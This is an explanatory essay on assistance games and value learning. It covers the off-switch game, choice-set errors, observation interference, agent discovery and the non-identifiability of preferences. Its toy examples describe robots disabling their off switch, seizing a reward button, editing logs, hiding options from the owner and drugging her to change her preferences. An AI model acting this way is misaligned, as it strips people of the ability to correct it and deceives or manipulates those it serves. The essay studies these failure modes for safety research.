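Here π(U) is the probability that H lets an action worth U go ahead, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that H overrules what R would have done on its own. The first term is what R gains because H's choice depends on U. The second is what R would lose by waiting if the switch went off at random, for example when lightning struck it. In the worked example, the corresponding terms are 4.8(1 − 2ε) and 0.8 + 0.4ε. When ε is 0.5, the first term is zero, and waiting for the owner is worth no more than waiting for a coin toss. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers arbitrary beliefs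 and patterns of human error, and finds that R's choice depends on only five statistics.

To have an incentive to wait, R needs a signal that varies with what the owner wants, but the signal doesn't have to come from a player outside the environment. In the same analysis, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the modeller treats H as an ordinary part of the environment, her decision becomes a chance event with a fixed probability, unrelated to U, and R never strictly prefers to wait. This seems to support the split between human and robot. But in a folded model of the kind that Fern and Shah used, which has no second player, R still has the incentive to wait because the human's behaviour depends on θ.

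The game also gives R only one source of information about U, the button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them and then decide. Suppose the button gives the wrong signal 20% of the time, while R can read the owner's face through a camera and is wrong, independently, 10% of the time. Obeying the button is worth 4 and going by her face is worth 5. Having both is also worth 5, because R does better to go by her face whenever the two disagree. R therefore loses nothing by disabling the button, but the owner then has no way to stop R if it has overestimated its skill at reading faces.

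People reveal what they want in many ways, as Wentworth's argument about the "entire" channel implies, so this limitation matters more for a real owner than for H. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that a CIRL robot's willingness to accept correction is easy to lose, but suggests that robots that come close to accepting correction may still avoid the worst outcomes.

### Why a robot would seize the button

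None of the robots so far has a reason to want the button for its own sake. Their reward is U, so if one of them took the button and pressed "go ahead", it would get the same as if it had acted without asking. Things change if a designer makes the signal itself the goal, for instance by paying the robot 10 whenever the button records a go-ahead:

| What the robot does | Value if the reward is U | Value if the reward is 10 for a recorded go-ahead |
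|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 2 | 0 |
| Waits, with a reliable button | 6 | 6 |
| Waits, with ε at 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
| Seizes the button, records a go-ahead and acts | 2 | 10 |

With a reliable button, both robots earn 6 by waiting, but only the robot whose reward comes from the signal gains by seizing the button, which is a form of wireheading. *AssistanceZero* argues more generally that assistance games remove incentives for deception because the assistant's performance depends on the true reward, not on human feedback.

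This separates Wentworth's keyboard cases into two kinds. The cat, the filter, and an accidental seizure of the keyboard can all mislead a robot that has the right goal. A robot that deliberately seizes the keyboard to control what gets typed has the wrong goal. In the discussion under *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, Wentworth and his critic agreed about such a robot. If its objective is to maximize the numbers that arrive from a keyboard, it may know which ones a cat typed, but it has no reason to discount them.

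A robot that has to learn its goal may not distinguish the two cases as clearly. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that an advanced agent will find a basic ambiguity in the data about its goal. If people send it a large reward to show that something about the world pleases them, it may suppose that sending the reward pleased them, and no observation can refute that. Given a few assumptions, they conclude that the agent will intervene in whatever procedure supplies the data. They see an analogous failure in approximate solutions to assistance games. They list inverse reinforcement learning among the approaches that might avoid the problem, though they have concerns about it.

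An assistant learns from a record of human actions, so the natural analogue is an ambiguity between what the owner did and what the record shows. Suppose a log shows whether the owner takes down the tea tin or the coffee tin each morning, and she always takes the one she wants. The assistant, R, makes tea perfectly but spoils one coffee in ten, and it can edit the log.

| | Goal: serve the drink she reached for | Goal: serve the drink in the log |
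|---|---|---|
| R leaves the log alone and follows it | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| R writes "tea" every morning and serves tea | 0.70 | 1.00 |

R does better by editing the log only if it gives the log-based goal a probability above 0.9. While the log is accurate, both goals fit the data equally well, so watching the owner for longer doesn't change that probability. R couldn't find out which goal is correct by experiment either, because it doesn't observe its reward, and if the owner complained, her complaint would reach R as one more entry in a record. R's behavior therefore depends on the probability it started with. In CIRL, the log-based goal has a probability of zero by definition because R observes H's actions themselves, but a physical robot has only records of them.

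Cohen had raised the problem of records earlier, in *IRL in General Environments*. He wrote that researchers often don't specify how raw observations become a record of human actions, or which actions were available to the human. He thought the usual descriptions made inverse reinforcement learning sound nearly complete, as though it needed only a better learning algorithm and an add-on to identify human actions in a video feed.

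A CHAI researcher answered that nobody who had spent a year there believed it was nearly complete. The researcher also rejected Cohen's test case, an idealized agent like AIXI, because the systems people build won't look anything like it. Cohen replied that any competent agent needs a world model close to the truth, and that ideal Bayesian reasoning leads to one too. A failure of the ideal agent should therefore reappear in competent approximations of it, unless there is a particular reason it wouldn't. The researcher thought it was a mistake to divide an agent into goals, a world model and planning. The exchange ended without agreement. The example with the log assumes this division, because R keeps an explicit list of possible goals. It's hard to say what the ambiguity would look like in a system without such a list.

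### Options the human never had

Even a perfect record of what the owner did can mislead a robot that is wrong about what else she could have done. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

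The error enters through the human model. For a Boltzmann-rational person choosing from a set C, the probability of choice c is

$$P(c \mid \theta, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, r_\theta(c'))}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over everything the person could have chosen. The robot has to assume what that set is, and if it assumes wrongly, it will draw the wrong conclusion from a choice it saw correctly. When the person picks something outside the assumed set, the robot can tell that it has made a mistake and fall back on safe behaviour. Freedman and colleagues therefore study cases in which the person's choice is in the assumed set.

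They simulated people who demonstrated routes across four grids containing lava, and then let a robot infer how much the person minded lava and long routes. They measured regret, which here means how much less the robot earned than a robot that knew the person's real options. It can be negative, because a mistaken assumption sometimes makes the robot more confident in the right answer. Each row covers 24 pairs of real and assumed sets:

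| Could the person choose the best option? | The robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most of the mistakes did no harm. Freedman and colleagues also proved that the expected regret is zero if swapping the real and assumed sets gives an equally likely case and the person would make the same choice from either set. Every harmful mistake is then matched by an equally likely one that helps by the same amount.

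The high average in the last row comes from a few cases with very high regret, the worst at 24.7. In these cases, the person chooses the worst of the options the robot assumes she has. Suppose she has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and takes the slightly better one. If every other route the robot assumes she has is shorter and safer, it concludes that she prefers long routes through lava.

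Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large assumed set, which makes this last kind of mistake less likely. The blocked coffee shelf in the kitchen shows a limit to this advice. The owner wants coffee but can reach only the tea tin, while R believes she can reach both. R has added an option she didn't have, which was a fairly mild mistake in the simulations because a person with two or more real options picks the best of them, so the robot's set contains something worse than her choice. But this owner has only one real option, the tea tin, and it is the worst thing in R's set for her, so R infers the opposite of what she wants. A larger set wouldn't help, since R already assumes she has more options than she does.

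Freedman and colleagues drew most of their sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic, but they also tested one plausible human habit. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal square, because in ordinary speech a goal is where one stops. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava altogether. This small error gave a regret of 0.67, well above the average for most of the random mistakes.

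### What the human sees

The shopper missed the cheap peanuts by chance, but a robot could also hide them from her. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether a robot with exactly the same goals as the human would ever do this. In their model, each player has a set of possible observations, and the probability of each pair of observations depends on the new state and the actions both players just took. The players no longer necessarily see the state or each other's actions.

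This is enough to represent most of the keyboard problem. The keystrokes become R's observation, and their probabilities can depend on what the owner typed, where the cat was and whether R had seized the keyboard. The model can therefore describe the kind of channel the commenter said people have, one that works but can be tampered with.

R interferes with H's observations if it takes an action when another available action would have had the same effect on the state and the reward but given H strictly more information. Interference isn't always the best policy. In one example, R tries to install software on a remote machine and succeeds half the time. H can then run an experiment, which yields a reward of 1 if the installation worked and -2 if it didn't. If she can't tell whether it worked, she does best not to run the experiment, and the pair earn nothing. If R turns on the error log first,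 she runs the experiment only when it will work, and they earn 0.5 on average, so the optimal robot shows her its errors. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a system on people's judgements of its behaviour and can reward it for hiding error messages.

R provably never needs to interfere with H's observations if they already determine everything R sees, so that R has no private information. But when R knows something that H doesn't, interference can be the only way to tell her. Suppose H is choosing among the available versions of a program, and only R can see which versions will work with her other software. If R can't send messages, its best option is to hide the incompatible versions from her list. In some games, every optimal pair of policies requires R to interfere.

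Whether the shortened list contains less information depends on what H knows. If she doesn't know how R chooses what to hide, she has lost part of the list. If she knows that R hides exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the list which ones will work. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal policy pair that avoids interference in that sense. A free and unlimited message channel from R to H also removes the need to hide anything for this purpose. They don't expect such a channel to solve the problem in practice, because messages take up people's time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

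R may also interfere to learn about θ. In another example, H picks one of two computers for a job. She cares a lot about whether the processor is a graphics or an ordinary one, and only slightly about who made it. Both computers available today are ordinary, so her choice will reveal only the slight preference. R can disguise one as a graphics machine and learn from her choice what to book for her later. H could reveal the strong preference without the disguise if the two had agreed on a code, such as "pick the first computer if you prefer graphics", but she would have to give up the computer she likes better today. R doesn't need the disguise if both players can send each other messages freely.

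Human error gives R another reason to interfere with what H observes, even when neither player has private information. Suppose H must choose one of two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7 with equal probability. R can show her a full manual, which tells her which setting is right and how much it is worth, or a short summary, which tells her only which is right. With the summary, she compares an expected 4 with 0. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, she chooses correctly 98% of the time and averages 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly only 73% of the time when 1 is at stake, and her overall average falls to 3.86. Emmons and colleagues prove that for any positive β, there is some game in which R's best policy is to interfere.

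This result depends heavily on the human model. Boltzmann rationality makes errors depend only on the difference in value between the options, so the short summary helps by making the stakes more even. The formula has no term for the difficulty of reading a long manual, which is the more obvious reason to prefer a summary.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a simple shopping game. Each of five products has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. H sees one quality of every product, and R sees the other quality of some of them. R can hide products before H chooses. The researchers varied how reliably H chooses and how much R knows, and ran 30,000 trials in each setting.

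When H chooses almost at random, R does best to hide four products, making the choice for her, even if it knows less than she does. A random choice from all five products is worth 1 on average. If R has private quality information about two products and leaves only the most promising product on display, the average rises to about 1.21. A perfectly reliable H who chooses among all five by the quality she can see gets about 1.33, so hiding four from her would lower the payoff. As H becomes more reliable, R has to weigh what it can convey by hiding products against the information it destroys. R gains more from hiding some products when it knows more that H doesn't, and if it has no private information, every product it hides lowers the payoff.

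In the kitchen, R might put the coffee tin out of sight because it knows the coffee is stale. The owner then takes down the tea. If R updates on this as though she could have taken either tin, it makes the same mistake as when it blocked the shelf. The formal R wouldn't make this mistake, since its model includes its own actions, but a second robot that learned from that morning's log might.

Emmons and colleagues' model differs from CIRL only in what the players can see. θ is still fixed, R still knows who H is, and R can change what H observes but cannot alter her mind. Emmons and colleagues show that if H knows the game and R's policy, interference makes her less certain but leaves her probabilities accurate, which is why they avoid the word "deception". But an owner who doesn't know that her robot hides stale coffee will look at the shelf and conclude that she has run out.

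## Learning who the players are and what game they play

In every game so far, the robot R has known from the start which part of the world is the human H and what the rules are. A robot arriving in a real kitchen would have to work out both. Demski and Garrabrant describe value learning as learning the goals of an agent that is inconsistent and less intelligent than the learner. The learner must first identify that agent, which in the kitchen means telling the owner apart from a guest, a cat and a thermostat.

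The natural reply is that R can learn from data who the players are and what game they play, as it can any other unknown facts. Researchers have made parts of this reply precise enough to see where it works.

### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's observation that people explain some things by their mechanism and others by their goals. Newton's laws predict the curve of a falling stone, which we couldn't predict by supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground. A neural network that plays Go is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but we can describe what it does briefly by saying that it wants to win.

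Orseau and colleagues turn this into a calculation with two kinds of description. A device description is a rule that gives the system's next output from its inputs and outputs so far. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. Averaging over all the device descriptions gives a probability $M_d$ for the behaviour that the observer saw, and averaging over all the agent descriptions gives a probability $M_g$. If the observer starts with even odds, then

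$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The calculation compared two hypotheses: that the triangle was a device, whose next move depended only on its last move and what was in the cell in front of it, or that it was an agent that wanted one of the balloons. The device hypothesis still allowed more than 10^14 rules. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculation favoured a device by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the calculation favoured an agent by about 900 to one. The calculation still favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to cover a 36-step route, because the balloon it reached was hard to get to.

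In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to a different one. When the agent was limited to a single goal for the whole trip, the agent description did much worse than the device description. It did much better once Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal. Whether the observer classes the triangle as an agent therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

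The method also assumes a clearly identified system with given inputs and outputs, so somebody has already decided that the triangle is the system. In the kitchen, R has to decide what the system is. It could run the calculation on the owner, on her right arm alone, or on the owner and the cat together, but it would have no rule for choosing among the answers.

A further difficulty arises when the system can do only a few things. Suppose the owner takes the left-hand tin every morning, and it holds tea. The descriptions "takes the left tin" and "wants tea" are about equally short and fit her behaviour equally well.

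### Would it have acted differently?

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose settling such cases by experiment. Roughly, they count a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. We could apply this test to the owner by swapping the two tins and telling her. If she now reaches to the right, she wanted the tea, but if she still takes the left-hand tin, the device description was better.

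The paper's example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.75 the mouse ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1, these figures swap, and a mouse that knows about the change goes left.

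To find agents systematically, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a companion called its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is the mechanism for the mouse's position, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Change one mechanism at a time, hold the others fixed and see which mechanisms respond. The mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and in the cheese.
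2. Test whether the mouse cares about a variable for its own sake by cutting that variable off from its effects. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so the mouse still responds to changes there.
3. Cut the mouse's choice off from its effects. A genuine decision rule then stops responding, because nothing the mouse wants depends on it any more.
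4. Label the variables that pass these tests as decisions and utilities, and group the connected ones into agents.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the true game under five assumptions. Two of them are hard to meet for a robot in a kitchen. The experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way, and every agent must respond optimally to each change. Part of the second assumption is easy to meet with people, because the experimenter can tell them what has changed.

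A thermostat is a harder case. If somebody rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a definition that ignores how a system came about and depends on whether its internal states can be consistently interpreted as those of a system solving a POMDP. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way. The two definitions could give R different lists of agents for the same kitchen.

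Kenton and colleagues also apply their procedure to the assistance game, where it gives the wrong answer. H and R share one utility, so the grouping step assigns all their decisions to a single agent. This violates one of the five assumptions, and Kenton and colleagues hope to repair the grouping step in later work. The merger has a precedent in the 2016 proof about CIRL, which also replaces the two players with one coordinator. But R needs to know which decisions carry information about θ, and only H's do. R knows which motors are its own, so it could remove them from the merged agent. It would have more trouble with a guest who only wants the owner to enjoy her drink, because the procedure would merge the guest with the owner.

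The answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the real utility is missing from the model, the procedure labels its direct causes as utilities. A robot that keeps track of the tins but not the cups would conclude that the owner wants a tea tin on the counter. The answer depends on the model's level of detail too. Kenton and colleagues analyse a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward they will bring. These are two agents in a detailed model and a single agent in a coarser one, and both models are accurate. The person in Wentworth's essay who plays idle games while part of them wishes they would work might also be one agent or two, depending on the level of detail.

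If R solved all these problems, it would have a list of agents containing the owner, the guest and the cat, since a cat adapts when its food moves. No definition of an agent specifies whose goals R should serve, so R would need a further criterion. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a formal one.

### Which game is she playing?

A robot that has identified the owner still has to know whether she is acting to tell it something or just going about her morning. It can treat this as one more unknown.

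Let θ be a or b with even odds, and let the owner pick x or y at each turn. How often she picks x depends on θ and on which game she is playing:

| | Probability of x if θ is a | Probability of x if θ is b |
|---|---|---|
| She ignores the robot | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| She teaches the robot | 0.95 | 0.05 |

After she picks *x*, a robot that knows she is ignoring it assigns a probability of 0.6 to *a*, and one that knows she is teaching assigns 0.95. A robot that started with even odds on the two games averages the probability of *x* across them. That average is (0.6 + 0.95)/2 = 0.775 under *a* and (0.4 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225 under *b*, so the robot assigns a probability of 0.775 to *a*.

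Her choice tells R nothing about which game she is playing, because x has an overall probability of one half in both. Teachers differ from people who ignore the robot in how consistent they are, and one choice can't show consistency. Suppose she picks x again. The probability of two x's is

$$\tfrac12(0.6^2 + 0.4^2) = 0.26 \quad\text{if she ignores R,}\qquad \tfrac12(0.95^2 + 0.05^2) = 0.4525 \quad\text{if she teaches}$$

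The probability that she is teaching rises from 0.5 to about 0.64 (0.4525/0.7125), and the probability of *a* rises to 0.89. If she had picked *y* the second time, the probability that she is teaching would have dropped to 0.17.

Suppose R acts only when it is more than 90% sure of θ. If it assumes that she is teaching, it acts after a single x. If it assumes that she is ignoring it, it waits for six in a row, and if it starts out unsure which game she is playing, it waits for three. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching is the worse mistake, because R then acts after one choice with 95% confidence and is wrong 40% of the time. The opposite mistake usually just makes R take longer than it needs to. So in this example, R does well to be unsure about the game.

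R could learn which game it was in only because the two games predicted different behaviour. An owner who ignores the robot but is very consistent would also pick x with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, and R could never distinguish her from a teacher. This does no harm here, since x is evidence for a in both cases. Being unable to tell them apart would matter in the game with paperclips and staples, where a teacher and a lone expert make different things for the same θ.

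An owner who teaches with the opposite code, picking x with probability 0.05 when θ is a and 0.95 when θ is b, would cause more trouble. R can't detect the reversal, just as it can't detect the swapped labels in the folded model. If R starts out considering the two codes equally likely, its probability that θ is a will still be 0.5 after a thousand x's.

### What no amount of watching can settle

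Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that all human behaviour is open to this kind of reversal. They describe a person by a reward function r and a planner p. The planner, which contains all her rationality and biases, turns a reward function into a policy. They generously assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π, meaning what she would do in every possible state. The observer only has to split π into a planner and a reward function with p(r) = π.

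Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward function r, there is a planner p such that p(r) = π. This holds because p can be the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

One alternative is especially awkward. For any planner p, define its negation by (−p)(r) = p(−r). Then

$$(-p)(-r) = p(-(-r)) = p(r) = \pi$$

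A rational person with some reward function therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational person with the opposite one. In the kitchen, an owner who wants coffee and has a β of 2 takes the coffee tin 88% of the time. An owner who wants tea and has a β of −2 tends to pick whatever she likes less, so she takes the coffee tin just as often.

Watching a person in many different environments can resolve some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one, because the two owners act alike in all of them. The experiments in *Discovering Agents* don't resolve it either. If somebody swaps the tins, both owners adapt in the same way, and the procedure gets the direction of their wishes right only because it assumes that agents pursue their utilities.

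When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that produces them. Negating both adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity can't separate a reasonable account of a person from its opposite. Some absurd accounts are also about as short as any account could be:

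- The person wants nothing, and her planner produces π regardless.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else. Everything she does is then exactly what she wants.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the rewards are the negatives of those in the previous account.

Any account that fits must contain enough information to reproduce π, and the absurd accounts contain very little else. A reasonable account must also record where the person goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that recording such errors makes the reasonable account longer, but they leave this as a conjecture because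 nobody has a formal definition of "reasonable". If the difference were 20 bits, a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd account by about a million to one, and no observation would change those odds. Program length also depends on the programming language. One could rig a language to make the true account very short, so their results hold only for languages without such tricks.

An earlier theorem shows that, whatever a robot does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible. In the kitchen, a robot that knows nothing about the owner's wishes can toss a coin to choose between coffee and tea and be wrong half the time. No other policy gives it a better guarantee.

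Armstrong and Mindermann don't see this as a reason for despair. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about rewards or planners, which nobody can derive from observation alone. People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention a promising method that starts from a noisily rational planner and adapts it to fit someone with systematic biases.

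CIRL's human model already includes the normative assumption that H tends to choose what is better for her, so the theorem doesn't refute CIRL. It does show that R couldn't have learned this assumption and that a designer has to supply it.

R needs only a weak assumption to learn which drink its owner prefers. Suppose R starts out 99% sure that she isn't anti-rational and thinks she is equally likely to prefer either drink. After seeing her choose the same drink on enough mornings, R will be 99% sure that she prefers it. Smaller failings of rationality are harder to deal with, since few designers would be 99% sure how far a tired person's late-night choices reflect what she wants.

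The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence about how the owner's brain reaches decisions might rule out an anti-rational planner. But to use that evidence, R would have to know which brain signals stand for wanting something, and that looks like another normative assumption.

### When the true game is not on the list

A robot that doesn't know which game it is playing is in one larger game, whose hidden variable is the pair of θ and the true game. Someone still has to list the possible games, and realizability fails if the true one is not on the list.

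Without realizability, the robot's predictions are affected least. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian learner never predicts much worse than any hypothesis on its list. If it starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of one in a thousand, its total log loss will exceed that hypothesis's by at most about 10 bits, however long it goes on. But its beliefs can oscillate forever, and its estimates of hidden variables, including θ in an assistance game, can be bad.

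This can happen with the numbers from the teaching example. Suppose R is certain that the owner is playing the game in which she ignores it, but in fact her choices have nothing to do with θ, and she picks x half the time. Every x multiplies R's odds on a by 1.5, and every y divides them by 1.5. R will go back and forth forever between being more than 99% sure of a and more than 99% sure of b.

The list of possible games is harder to write when the human is also reasoning about the robot, because a teacher has a reason to stop teaching once R has understood. Suppose θ is a, and the owner teaches for three turns, picking x each time. She then goes back to ignoring the robot, and her next ten choices are six x's and four y's. R's list has only two games, one in which she always teaches and one in which she never does. After three turns, R's probability for a is 0.94. After all thirteen, R is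 about 99% sure that she was never teaching, and its probability for a has fallen to 0.89. A robot that knew she had taught for three turns and then stopped would be more than 99.9% sure of a.

The modeller can add this strategy to the list. But an owner who knows about the longer list may now have a better strategy, and that one may not be on the list. How she should teach depends on what she thinks R expects. If she thinks R expects teaching, one x is enough, but if she thinks R is watching her habits, she needs six. R has to guess which she believes. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of regress to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, in which a man tries to work out which of two cups holds poison from what his opponent thinks he thinks.

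CIRL stops the regress by making the rules common knowledge, meaning that both players know them, both know that the other knows them, and so on without end. Proofs about optimal pairs also assume that each player already has a policy that fits the other's. Without these assumptions, each player needs a prior with a "grain of truth", one that gives positive probability to what the other player will really do. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players with such priors learn to play an approximate Nash equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game.

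The grain of truth problem is to find a set of strategies that contains each player's best responses when that player is uncertain which strategies in the set the others are using. In most machine learning, realizability, the assumption that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses, may be unrealistic but is at least consistent. Demski and Garrabrant note that it can be inconsistent when there are several players.

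Some small sets of strategies contain the best response to any mixture of their members. Wyeth and colleagues describe one for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each strategy cooperates until a fixed round, or until another player defects, and then defects forever. This set is much too narrow to describe a person. The set of all strategies is too large, because nobody can spread a useful prior over it. The set of all computable strategies fails because no ordinary program can work out the best response to all of them, which is also why AIXI cannot model a second AIXI. Game theorists proved several impossibility results, and 22 years passed before anyone found a rich set that works.

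### What reflective oracles solve, and at what cost

The solution uses the reflective oracles of Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano. If two programs each run the other to predict its output, neither finishes. A program with a reflective oracle can instead query it on whether some program would produce a given output with probability greater than q. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above q and no if it is below. If the probability equals q, it may return either answer at random.

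A program could ask an oracle whether the program itself is more than 50% likely to output "heads", and then do the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always output "tails", and if it always said no, the program would always output "heads", so either answer would be wrong. The oracle can be consistent only by saying yes half the time, so that the program outputs "heads" half the time. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that there is an oracle that stays consistent on all such questions at once.

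Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied this in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, consider that version an incomplete answer to Kalai and Lehrer and supply the missing construction and proofs. Their set contains every strategy that a program can carry out with the oracle's help, including all computable strategies and a best response to any reasonable prior over the set. Bayesian players with suitable priors over this set eventually play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in any infinitely repeated computable game.

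Wyeth and colleagues also study players who don't know the rules. A purely Bayesian player can get stuck in an unknown game because it believes exploring is too dangerous. They therefore use Thompson sampling, in which a player draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as though that hypothesis were true, then draws again. In any computable game, the probability that such a player's strategy is within any chosen margin of a best response to the others tends to 1 over time.

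These players can still treat an opponent as part of the environment. This answers part of the critics' objection, because a player doesn't need to be told in advance where the environment ends and the other player begins.

Besides having unlimited computing power, the agents have to know every consequence of their beliefs, as Demski and Garrabrant point out. Wyeth and colleagues show that a computer could approximate the agents' strategies more and more closely but could never compute how close it had come. All the players must also use the same oracle, and Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibrium result is natural only insofar as it is natural to give the players a common oracle. The shared oracle brings back a kind of common knowledge because it settles how everyone predicts everyone else, but an owner and her robot have nothing like it.

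Even with a shared oracle, the players might settle into an equilibrium in which R is no help. Suppose the owner picks x and y at random and R ignores what she picks. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium, but R is right about θ only half the time.

The theorem about unknown games also assumes that every player observes a reward at each step, but a CIRL robot never observes its reward. R could use the method only if somebody added a reward signal, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued that a robot that learns from such a signal may have a reason to tamper with it. The 2026 learning algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues are closer to the kitchen example, because their assistant sees only the human's actions. But it already knows who the human is and which actions she can take.

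## Human values as something the robot can change

CIRL assumes that nothing in the game can change the reward parameter θ. A real owner's wishes depend on the state of her brain, which changes with sleep, alcohol, drugs, advertising and conversation. As Wentworth argues in *Humans Are Embedded Agents Too*, no physical barrier stops an AI from modifying people, deliberately or by accident. An AI that recognizes people only by their appearance could fail to notice that someone had been drugged or even replaced.

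A modeller can easily write down a θ that changes. The transition function then gives the probability of each new state together with each new θ:

$$P(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a^R_t)$$

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues fix the sequence of the owner's preferences in advance. This covers an owner whose tastes drift on their own, but not one whose robot changes them, for example by drugging her. If the robot R can change her preferences θ, the instruction to maximize her reward has more than one meaning.

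### Starting values and later values

R could aim at the values the owner had at the start, θ₀, or at whatever values she has at each later time, θ_t:

$$\text{starting values: } \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t; \theta_0) \qquad\qquad \text{later values: } \sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t; \theta_t)$$

The two sums are equal when θ is constant, so nobody who defines a CIRL game has to choose between them.

Suppose R can carry out one of two projects for its owner. Project A is worth 10 if θ is a, Project B is worth 4 if θ is b, and each is worth nothing otherwise. The values a and b are equally likely. R can ask the owner which project she prefers, but it also has a drug that makes anyone prefer A.

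| What R does | Average worth by her starting values | Average worth by her later values |
|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | 5 | 5 |
| Does B without asking | 2 | 2 |
| Asks, then does the project she prefers | 7 | 7 |
| Gives her the drug, then does A | 5 | 10 |

If R aims to satisfy the human's starting values, its best plan is to ask her. Giving her the drug gains R nothing, because a project is worth the same by her old values whether or not she has taken the drug. Giving it before asking would lower R's payoff by 2, since R would learn nothing from her answer. If R aims to satisfy her later values, giving her the drug is the best plan by a wide margin. R then earns 10 by her new values, but she gets only 5 by her old ones.

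The robot in an ordinary CIRL game tries to satisfy the human's starting values, but its model leaves out the drug's effect on them, so it has no motive to give her the drug. If she takes a dose by accident, however, she will ask for A whatever she wanted before, and the robot will believe her. It will then always do A, expecting a value of 10, although A is worth only 5 by her starting values.

With even odds, knowing about the dose wouldn't help the robot, because A is also the better guess without any information. It does help if the owner is more likely to want B. If the probability of a is only 0.2, asking a sober owner is worth 5.2. After an accidental dose, a robot that doesn't model the drug does A and gets 2, while one that knows about the dose ignores her answer, does B and gets 3.2.

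Real systems may also learn to change people's values even though their designers assume that values are constant. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that this assumption can lead existing alignment methods to reward a system for influencing its users in ways they may not want. For example, a system might learn by trial and error from the ratings owners give afterwards. If giving the drug earns 10 and asking a question earns 7 on average, training favours the drug, even though nobody chose the owners' later values as the training target. A shorter planning horizon can partly help. If the drug took a week to work, a system that counted only today's rating would gain no reward from giving it.

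### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

The drug is a form of wireheading, which means raising the measured reward by acting on whatever produces the measurement. Demski and Garrabrant start from a simpler form, in which AIXI seizes the button its programmers use to reward it, much like the robot that earned 10 for each recorded go-ahead. The programmers could replace the button with a box inside the agent that works out what reward people would want to give, and could have the box punish any attempt to modify it. But an agent that aims for high output from the box will still tamper with it once it finds a way.

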